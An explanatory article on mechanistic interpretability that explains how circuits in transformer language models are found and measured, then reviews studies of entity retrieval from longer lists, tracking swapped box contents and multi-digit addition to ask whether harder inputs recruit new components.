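# How circuits in language models change as instances of one task get harder

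## What a circuit is and how its response to harder inputs is measured

A circuit is the set of parts inside a neural network that together produce one behaviour, such as picking the right form of a verb or adding two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's answers from its internal calculations, have found most of the known circuits in language models using short, easy prompts, because small models can handle them and are the easiest to analyse. But nearly every task has easier and harder instances. A list can have three items or thirty, a sum can involve two-digit or eight-digit numbers, and a question can require one fact or a chain of four. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses the same parts for easy and hard instances, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers count the parts.

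### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) to the vector at each position. The attention heads bring in information from that position and earlier ones, and the MLP transforms the information already there. Layers add to the vector and never replace it, so it serves as a shared channel, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

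Applying that last matrix to the residual stream halfway up the stack shows which tokens already score highest there. This method, called the logit lens, takes little compute. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that its evidence is only correlational, because a token can show up in the lens without later layers using it. In the early layers of some models, the lens often just returns the input token.

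A component is a part of the model treated as a single unit: an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A connection (an "edge" in most papers) runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still popular for this work, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and 32,491 connections. A circuit for a task is a subset of the model's components and connections, ideally the smallest, that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on that task.

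### Finding a circuit and testing it

The basic tool is ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with an uninformative value, then checking how the answer changes. Replacing the output with zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because the component may never output zero in normal use. Using the component's average output over many prompts is milder, but the average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if the real outputs lie around a circle, their average is at the centre, where there are no real outputs.

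Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, avoids this problem by using a real value from another prompt. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, illustrate it with subject-verb agreement. The model should put more probability on "are" than on "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and the reverse after "The key on the cabinet". Researchers run the model on the singular prompt and store its internal values, then run it on the plural prompt while replacing the value passed along a single connection with the stored singular one. If the preference for "are" drops, that connection was carrying information about whether the subject was singular or plural. If the preference does not change, the connection probably was not carrying that information, although another route may have compensated. Because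 the two prompts differ only in number, the swap does not disturb the model's general processing of English.

Repeating this for every connection in a large model takes too much computation, so most recent work estimates the effects from gradients. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two stored values by the slope of the score at the receiving component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) refined it by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts, because the slope at one point can be near zero even where the connection matters. A researcher can then rank the connections by estimated effect and add them, largest first, until the selection is good enough.

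"Good enough" has a definition, faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. Let *m* be the full model's score on the normal prompt, *b* its score on the contrasting prompt, and *c* its score on the normal prompt when every connection outside the circuit receives the contrasting prompt's value. Then

F = (c − b) / (m − b).

Suppose the score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one, and the full model gets 0.80 on "keys" and −0.60 on "key". A circuit that gets 0.59 has a faithfulness of 1.19 / 1.40, or 85%, which is a common target. A value above 100% is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer. Some researchers therefore also test *completeness*, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as whether ablating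 the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole model.

The procedure behind this formula varies between studies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in what they ablated, what value they replaced it with, and at which token positions, and such choices can greatly change the score of the same circuit. Tests also differ in whether they keep all the outgoing connections of a selected component or only the connections that were themselves selected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all of them raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

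Hanna and colleagues (2025) study only tasks their models can do, reasoning that a model that fails a task may have no behaviour to locate. Harder inputs bring a model closer to failure. As its score *m* falls towards *b*, the denominator of the formula shrinks, so a small change in the circuit's score produces a large change in faithfulness.

### Why "recruits more components" needs care

An ordinary transformer runs every head and every MLP layer on every input, so any component it is said to recruit for a harder problem was already running on easier ones. A component counts as recruited when its causal effect passes a threshold that the researcher sets.

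Elimadi (2026) shows how much this matters in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The study trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one in the standard way and one against deliberately disturbed inputs. Both stayed almost perfect at indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The table shows how many connections each copy needed to reach a given faithfulness.

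| Faithfulness required | Standard copy | Copy trained on disturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70%, the standard copy has the smaller subset. The two copies tie at 85%, and at 95% the standard copy needs eight times as many connections as the other, about half of the total. The tie is approximate because Elimadi tested only a coarse series of sizes. Elimadi counts a subset as a circuit only at 85% or above, but even within that range the gap grows from nothing to eightfold. The choice of threshold could affect a comparison of easy and hard prompts in the same way, so a claim that hard prompts need more connections means little unless it reports the threshold used, and preferably results at several thresholds.

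Fixing the size in advance does not remove the problem. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares circuits of one fixed size, then repeats the comparison with the smallest circuits that reach a faithfulness of 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, some circuits could also perform another task at the fixed size but largely lost that ability at the minimal size, probably because the fixed-size circuits included connections that their own task did not need. Other definitions use more than one cutoff. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits for individual prompts, which have their own cutoff.

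A circuit's measured size also depends on whether connections or whole components are counted. When Hanna and colleagues counted connections in their 2025 study, average circuit sizes ranged from 0.71% of the model for subject-verb agreement to 3% for a task about coloured objects. When they counted whole components, circuits took up around a quarter of the model, because including a component means including everything it sends out.

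### Five things that can happen

A mechanism is a way of computing the answer, described by what it computes rather than by which components carry it out. A pathway is the route information takes through particular components and token positions to reach the output. For example, a model might have to name the weekday a given number of days after Monday, with larger numbers making harder instances. As the number grows, any of the following could happen.

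- The same components do the same job: three heads count forward from Monday, whether the number is 2 or 9.
- More components do the same kind of job: one head counts forward when the number is 2, and four others count along with it when the number is 9.
- The weight shifts among mechanisms that were all present: an MLP layer recalls memorized answers while a group of heads counts, and recall contributes most of the answer at 2 but counting most of it at 9.
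- A different pathway takes over: at 2 the information goes straight from "Monday" to the end of the prompt, and at 9 it goes by way of the number's position, through heads that had no measurable effect before.
- A heuristic, a rule that works on many inputs but not all, decides the answer: the model names Tuesday whatever the number, which is correct for 1, 8 and 15 and wrong for everything in between.

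Real cases can combine these. For example, a new pathway may implement only a heuristic, and a shift of weight will look like recruitment if the mechanism that gains weight was previously just below the threshold.

A circuit's components can change without a change in its algorithm, the sequence of steps that leads to the answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head that copied the correct name in the "John and Mary" task stopped doing so about a tenth of the way through. Other heads took over such roles, and the measured steps of the algorithm stayed the same. These changes came from training rather than from harder inputs, but Bayat Makou and colleagues report something similar when only the frequency of the words in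 the prompt varies. The algorithm can also change while the components stay the same. A head that attends to the first item of a short list and the last item of a long one is in the circuit for both, but it follows a different rule in each case.

### Comparing two circuits

Four measures are commonly used, and a toy example with five connections shows how they can disagree. Each number below is the share of the task score lost by removing that connection. For simplicity, the shares are additive, so a circuit's faithfulness is the sum of its connections' shares. In a real model, connections interact, so one has to run the circuit to measure its faithfulness.

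| Connection | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.20 |

*Size at equal faithfulness* is the number of connections each circuit needs to reach the same faithfulness target. At a target of 85%, the easy circuit needs three connections (A, B and C, with a faithfulness of 90%) and the hard circuit needs four (A, D, E and B, with 96%). At a target of 95%, the easy circuit also needs D, so both circuits have four connections and size no longer grows with difficulty.

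*Overlap* is usually measured by Jaccard similarity, or "intersection over union", which divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. At the 85% target, the circuits share two of five connections, A and B, so their overlap is 0.4. This measure penalizes unequal sizes. A circuit of three connections and a circuit of four cannot score above 0.75 even if one contains the other entirely, so a circuit that only gains connections as inputs get harder will still look partly different. Recall, the share of one circuit's connections that the other includes, avoids that penalty but tends to be higher when the other circuit is large.

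The third measure, *cross-running*, tests each circuit on the other's inputs. The easy circuit keeps 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.55 of the score on hard inputs, whereas the hard circuit keeps 0.90 on easy ones. Size and overlap could not have revealed this asymmetry, which also occurs in real models. Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared a circuit for naming the category a word belongs to with a circuit for naming the country of a capital city. The two had a component overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Another pair of tasks with a similar overlap, 0.64, transferred well both ways. So zero and full overlap are informative, but values in between predict little about transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that even within one task,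 a circuit found on one variant often fails on another.

The remaining measure does away with the cutoff. A *soft circuit* gives every connection in the model a score, namely how much the task suffers when that connection goes, and leaves none out. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares soft circuits, among them 64 for addition problems of different lengths, by Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the connections in each condition, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each connection, and computes

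ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of connections. In the toy case the easy order is A, B, C, D, E and the hard order A, D, E, B, C. The squared differences add up to 16, and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2, a weak resemblance. The price of dropping the cutoff is that thousands of connections with next to no effect count as much in the ranking as the handful that do the work, an objection Hanna and colleagues had raised in 2024 against ranking all connections. Sun also grants that two soft circuits can differ while carrying out the same procedure.

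We can't tell from the four numbers what D and E compute. If they do what B does, the model is using more components for the same kind of work. If they do something else, the model is either relying more on another mechanism or using a different pathway instead. To find out which is happening, researchers have to patch with prompts designed to separate these cases, which is slower than counting.

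### When an easy-prompt circuit meets harder prompts

An explanation verified on easy prompts may be wrong about hard ones, and the usual check may not catch the error. The published circuit for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small was explained as an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the prompts harder by adding "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names occur twice, and then a further sentence about Mary. On these prompts the algorithm should fail. The full model still tended to answer correctly, but its margin for the right name, measured in logits, fell from 3.48 to 2.12 and then to 1.23. The circuit's margin changed little, going from 3.12 to 2.72 and then 3.17. Faithfulness, here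 the circuit's margin divided by the model's, therefore rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and then to 2.59.

The test itself caused this, because ablating everything outside the circuit cut the paths that carry the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates. Only the repeated "John" still reached those heads, so the circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer, which gave it an advantage over the full model.

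When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the harder prompts, they found the same 26 components but more connections, 120 and 130 compared with the original 110. Whether the model appears to recruit more on harder prompts therefore depends on whether we count components or connections. Even the connection counts are not directly comparable, because the new circuits were less faithful than the original, at 0.77 and 0.78. Predicting the model's behaviour on the hardest prompts from the original circuit would have given an almost unchanged margin, but the actual margin fell by about two thirds.

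## Retrieving one entity from a longer list

Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should answer "Ann". It cannot have memorized the answer in training, because that fact appears only in the prompt. The model has to link "Ann" and "pie" as it reads, then use the link to answer the question. Researchers call this linking *binding*, and the linked items, here a person and a food, form an entity group. Adding more groups makes the task harder while keeping the sentence pattern and the question the same.

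### What short lists suggested

Until 2025, most of the evidence came from lists of two to seven groups. It suggested that models retrieve an entity by its group's position in the list, not by its token position in the text. On this account, the model identifies "pie" as belonging to the second group, then retrieves the person from the second group.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA models two or three pairs at a time, for example that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked for each person's city. The model adds a marker, which they called a binding ID, to the vector of each name and a matching marker to the vector of its country. When they swapped the markers of the two countries, the model gave Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the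 markers of the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. Changing the token positions encoded in the vectors made little difference, so the marker was not just a token count. When they gave two pairs markers that lay close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. If a model has to fit markers for twenty pairs into the same space, some of them may end up too close to tell apart.

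The markers follow list order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of seven boxes and their contents, one of which began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B along which a box's place in the list increases. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The steps were not exact, and in this example a third step gave "map" again and a fourth gave "string", skipping the coat between them. Filler words before the list changed every token position but had almost no correlation with the value along this direction.

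Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a circuit for the same kind of task, also with seven boxes. In Llama 7B, 72 attention heads pass the place of the queried box to the last token, where some of them fetch the object at that place. With only those heads intact, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model (guessing would give 14%). Versions of the model given extra training on arithmetic reached 82%. A new search in those versions found 175 heads, which included most of the original 72 and served the same functions. Here extra training, rather than harder prompts, increased the number of components doing the same kind of work.

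### Three ways to find the answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) pointed out that position predicted the models' behaviour well only in the studies that used two or three groups and asked only about the last item of a group. The fit was already poor with seven groups. They tested up to 20 groups and proposed that models combine three mechanisms. Suppose the fourth group in a list is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?"

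- The *positional* mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the food from the fourth group.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "Tim" itself and fetches the food bound to it, wherever that is in the list.
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer, "tea".

The lexical mechanism seems the natural way to do the task, but the reflexive one is useful when the question is reversed to "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the vector for "Tim" cannot record that Tim goes with tea, and a search for a name marked "tea" would find nothing. However, at "tea", an attention head can copy in a pointer that refers back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, attention retrieves the pointer from the first "tea" and passes it to the last token, and a later layer follows it back to "Tim".

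Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this account by blocking attention from the entity named in the question to the entities in the list. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention to just the earlier copy of the same word and the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, brought accuracy down to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even with attention blocked to every entity in the list at every layer. The reflexive mechanism has to get its pointer from the list first, whereas the lexical one can work from the word in the question alone.

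### A prompt pair that separates the three

All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so we cannot tell from the answer which one produced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for activation patching in which each mechanism leads to a different word.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
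| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second prompt and stored the residual stream at the last token, at the last layer before the answer appears there. This vector holds the information the model will use to find what Ann loves. They then ran the model on the original prompt and inserted the stored vector at the same token and layer, so that the model searched the original list using information from the second prompt.

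If the vector holds a position, that position is "group 2", because Ann is in the second group of the second prompt. The model should then answer "jam", which is in group 2 of the original prompt. If the vector holds the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", although pie is paired with Pete in the original prompt. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

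"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the model might say it simply because the stored vector already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original list, such as "cod". A vector containing the answer would still make the model say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not say "cod" when they patched at the chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the vector holds a pointer at the chosen layer and the answer at the next, and the model can name words that are not in the list.

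### What happens as the list grows

The main experiments used nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They covered ten tasks, most with three entities per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". All nine models were tested on two of the tasks, but only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten. The results were similar across models and tasks, and remained so when the wording of each group in a list was chosen at random.

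In lists of 20, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, the model gave the answer that position predicted only about 20% of the time. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest, and their shares depended on where the answer stood within its group. If the answer came first, the reflexive mechanism contributed most, as the direction of attention would suggest. If it came last, the lexical mechanism contributed most, and if it came in the middle, both contributed.

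The 20% figure understates the influence of position, which also guided other answers, though imprecisely. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but these clustered around the group that position indicated and became rarer with distance from it. For example, when position indicated group 9, the model might answer from group 8 or 10.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with every list length from 3 to 20. The models relied on position for the first and last groups at every length, but relied on it less for the middle groups as the list grew. They also trained a simple classifier to read a group's place in the list from the model's internal vectors. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list grew from 5 groups to 10, 15 and 20. Feng and Steinhardt's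 closely spaced markers had suggested this crowding.

Lists with more groups are also longer, so length alone might cause the blurring. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with sentences that mention no entities, until each prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results for each padded list were much like those for the same list without padding, so the number of groups mattered more than length.

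Tests that measure only accuracy are consistent with this. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, retrieval gets steadily worse as interfering information accumulates, regardless of input length. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs a list can contain before a model's recall falls halfway from its single-pair score to chance. Pythia models reached that point at 3 to 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. Qwen2.5 7B reached it at 16. The decline was gradual, but they did not establish its cause. Their prompts also put distracting text between the list and the question, so the same models may manage longer lists in other tests.

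### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summed up their findings in a formula that gives every group in the list a score. Let *P*, *L* and *R* be the numbers of the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score of group *i* is

score(i) = a · N(i; P, σ²) + b · 1(i = L) + c · 1(i = R).

The first term is a normal distribution centred on group *P*, so groups near *P* also receive some of the score. Its width σ depends on how far down the list of *n* groups *P* lies: σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ. The expression 1(i = L) equals 1 for group *L* and 0 for every other group, so the lexical mechanism adds *b* to group *L* only. The reflexive mechanism likewise adds *c* to a single group. Both *b* and *c* can vary with position in the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result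 by the sum of the results.

In the four-group example, P = 2 (jam), L = 1 (ale) and R = 3 (pie). With the invented weights a = 5, b = 2 and c = 1, we can compare a narrow bell curve (σ = 0.5) with a wide one (σ = 2).

| Answer | Score, σ = 0.5 | Probability | Score, σ = 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale (lexical) | 0.54 + 2 = 2.54 | 18% | 0.88 + 2 = 2.88 | 62% |
| jam (positional) | 3.99 | 75% | 1.00 | 9% |
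| pie (reflexive) | 0.54 + 1 = 1.54 | 6% | 0.88 + 1 = 1.88 | 23% |
| tea (neither) | 0.00 | 1% | 0.60 | 6% |

The positional answer wins easily with the narrow curve, but the lexical answer wins with the wide one, even though *b* and *c* are the same. The only change is that the positional term now spreads its score over several groups, so none of them gets a much higher positional score than the others.

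To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R* that a list of 20 allows, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and used the rest for validation and testing. They measured fit by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 0 for distributions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task for each position of the answer in its group.

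| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, with spread | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

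The full formula averages 0.95. The older view, that the model picks the group at position *P*, averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups alike, because a forecast that puts everything on one group scores badly whenever the model picks the group next to it. Most of the improvement comes from letting position be imprecise, which by itself raises the average to about 0.76. The lexical and reflexive terms supply the rest. Removing the reflexive term lowers the score most when the answer comes first, and removing the lexical term lowers it most when the answer comes last, which matches the patching results. In Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula does about as well on the same task, at 0.92 to 0.94, but position without spread also reaches 0.53 to 0.56, so position seems to be more precise in that model.

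Because the formula describes averages over many prompts, it cannot show whether position is vague on each prompt or precise but often off by a group or two. It also has no terms for an interaction between the mechanisms seen in the patching experiments, where the lexical effect grew stronger when *L* was close to *P* and weaker when *L* was close to *R*.

A good fit also does not prove that every term is needed. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fits the same kind of mixture to the pronouns models choose, with terms for the pronoun bound to the person, the most recent pronoun and the stereotypical one. The similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995, but dropping the binding term often changed little and sometimes improved the fit, by 0.022 in one 13-billion-parameter model. Recency and stereotype accounted for most of the fit in that task. The case for the three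 retrieval mechanisms therefore rests more on the ablations than on the 0.95 fit, and binding may matter less in text where cruder cues usually give the right answer.

### Lists spread through a longer text

Real documents rarely present facts as a compact list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts with up to 500 tokens of filler, such as "this is a known fact", between one group and the next. The mix of mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the prompt became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained a little, but the positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

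They suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of long prompts, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". A fact near the start or end has a clear position, but one in the middle depends more on the lexical mechanism, which weakens as the text gets longer. The idea is plausible but only lightly tested, since the filler experiment covered one small model and one task. The match is also imperfect, because with the most padding the damage to position affected most of the first half of the list, not just the middle.

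### Recruited by difficulty, or there all along

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that models use the lexical and reflexive mechanisms to "compensate" for noise in the positional one. This could mean that models use these two mechanisms only on longer lists. Alternatively, all three could run on every list, with the positional mechanism masking the effects of the other two when the list is short.

Their formula supports the second reading. The weights *b* and *c* do not depend on *P*, so the formula gives the lexical and reflexive mechanisms the same strength whether position is precise or vague, and it still fits closely. When the answer was the middle item of its group, both fitted weights were low at the start of the list, level through the middle and higher again at the end. They should peak in the middle if the model strengthened these mechanisms to compensate for weak position. As the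 worked example showed, a wider bell curve is enough to change the answer without any change in the other two mechanisms.

The attention heads provide further evidence for this. A head determines how much attention to give each earlier token by comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from the earlier one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied these vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using lists of nine items and boxes. They isolated one part of the vectors that encodes list order, usually with two or three dimensions, and another that encodes the identity of the word, usually with nine or ten. The number of dimensions did not seem to depend on the length of the list. Both parts were present in the same heads. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention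 from the correct box to the wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. So at least for the positional and lexical mechanisms, a model does not need to use a separate set of heads when position becomes unreliable.

Without the lexical mechanism, a model can fail on lists longer than those it trained on. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text describing up to eight coloured shapes, each linked to an item, and asked which item went with a given colour. The model was perfect on up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. Using the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they found that it relied almost entirely on position. This worked at the lengths it had trained on, but the model had no other mechanism to use when position failed. They then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, again with no more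 than eight at a time. A shape's place in a picture doesn't help identify the answer, and the model switched to matching by content. It kept doing so when given text again, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Some of that gain may have come from training on longer inputs, since inserting meaningless tokens into the text-only training raised accuracy to 57.5%. However, the model trained with those tokens still relied mostly on position.

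Released models show a weaker version of the same contrast. Buzeta and colleagues found that the lexical signal was 1.82 times as strong as the positional one in Qwen 3, and 2.46 times as strong in the version of Qwen 3 that also handles images. In the two previous generations, the ratios for the two versions differed by only 0.06 and 0.12.

Of the five possibilities set out earlier, this case looks most like a shift of weight among mechanisms that were already present. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their formula only to lists of 20. Fitting it separately to lists of 3, 5, 10 and 20 would be a more direct test. If *b* and *c* stayed the same while σ grew, the mechanisms were there all along, but if *b* and *c* grew too, the model relies on them more in longer lists. Even separate fits would not show whether extra heads contribute on longer lists,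 because the formula describes what the model computes, not which heads compute it.

### When the contents change

Retrieving an entity can also get harder when entities move, even if the list stays the same length. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, described three boxes to Gemma and Llama models, with a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. They then told the models to swap the contents of R and S and asked what was in Box R. A model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or leave the record unchanged and apply the swap when it reads the question.

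The patching results favoured the second option. Information about the answer, "sock", came directly from the first mention of the sock, not through an updated record of Box R. Information about which boxes had changed places travelled separately and took effect mainly at the last token, where it redirected the search from R's original group to S's. The same pattern appeared with more boxes and with an extra swap that did not affect the answer. The model seems to keep the retrieval step it uses for an unchanged list and add a step before it that corrects where to look.

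In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Prakash and colleagues needed 72 heads for boxes whose contents never changed, but they used a different model and seven boxes, so we cannot tell from the two counts whether a swap takes more heads or fewer.

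## Adding numbers with more digits

Adding numbers with more digits takes more steps, whereas a model still has to fetch only one item from a longer list. Adding 7 and 8 involves one column of digits, while adding two eight-digit numbers involves eight, with a possible carry from each column to the next. People use the same procedure for both sums, and a model that had learned a general rule for addition could too.

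Two studies looked for such a rule in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The first was *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024), and its first author, Sun, published a fuller version alone in 2025. Both studies varied the length of each number from one to eight digits, which gives 64 classes of problem, and extracted a circuit for each class. The class (8, 2), for example, contains sums of an eight-digit number and a two-digit number, in that order.

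### What counts as stable

Sun and colleagues call a model *algorithmically stable* on a set of tasks if no two of its circuits for those tasks differ by more than a chosen amount. If two circuits do differ by more, they say the model undergoes an *algorithmic phase transition*. The later measure, *circuit stability*, is the average similarity between the circuits of two classes picked at random, with common classes picked more often. Algorithmic stability depends on the most dissimilar pair, so one unusual class is enough to make a model unstable. In the average used for circuit stability, one unusual class among 64 equally common ones affects only about 3% of the pairs.

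A model needs different circuits for addition and division, so stability is not always desirable. For sums of different lengths, however, both papers expect a capable model to use one procedure, and they treat a change of circuit as a change of procedure. Most of the doubts about their results concern that inference from circuit to procedure.

### From prompts to 64 circuits

In the first study, each prompt contained two solved sums and one unsolved sum, all with the same digit lengths. For example, a (2, 2) prompt had the lines "15 + 85 = 100", "65 + 12 = 77" and "43 + 90 =". For each class, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of problems with different answers. They patched the output of one attention head at a time from a run on the first problem into a run on the second, and ranked the heads by how far this restored the first problem's answer.

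They did not patch the MLP layers because they held that attention heads manipulate tokens while MLPs mainly store facts, so they probably missed much of the arithmetic. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B. They ran the model on sums such as 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from another sum, such as 261 + 512. In 51% of cases, only the last digit of the answer changed, in this example from 578 to 573.

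The 2025 study included the MLPs. Sun put three solved sums in each prompt and scored all of the model's connections, more than 79,000, with the gradient method described earlier. Each score estimates how much patching a connection would shift the model's predicted probabilities, summed over all the answer's digits. The model received the correct earlier digits at each step, so an early mistake could not affect later digits. This gave one soft circuit per class, and Sun compared them in pairs by rank correlation.

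### Five families

Sun links two classes if their rank correlation reaches a threshold, and classes joined by links form a family. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 classes form one family. Between 0.50 and 0.53, the classes with a much longer first number separate from those with a much longer second number. At 0.6, there are roughly five families.

| Family | Lengths of the two numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|
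| Equal length | the same | (7, 7) |
| One-digit difference | differ by one digit | (6, 7) |
| Longer first number | first is longer | (8, 2) |
| Longer second number | second is longer | (2, 7) |
| Single-digit second number | second has one digit | (8, 1) |

These descriptions are labels for clusters, not strict rules, and they overlap, since (2, 1) fits three of them. The count of five families also depends on the threshold, which is 0.6. About 80% of the families emerge between 0.58 and 0.79, so the count starts to climb steeply near 0.6. As the threshold approaches 1, every class becomes its own family.

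Sun found the same groups using t-SNE, a method that needs no threshold and places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. The map used only about three neighbours of each class, a setting that tends to produce small, tight clumps, so it is better evidence of which classes resemble each other than of how sharply the groups divide.

The families depend more on a problem's shape than on its length. The problems (7, 7) and (8, 8) are in the same family, although (8, 8) has two more digits to add. But lengthening only the second number by one digit, from (8, 1) to (8, 2) or from (6, 6) to (6, 7), moves a problem into another family.

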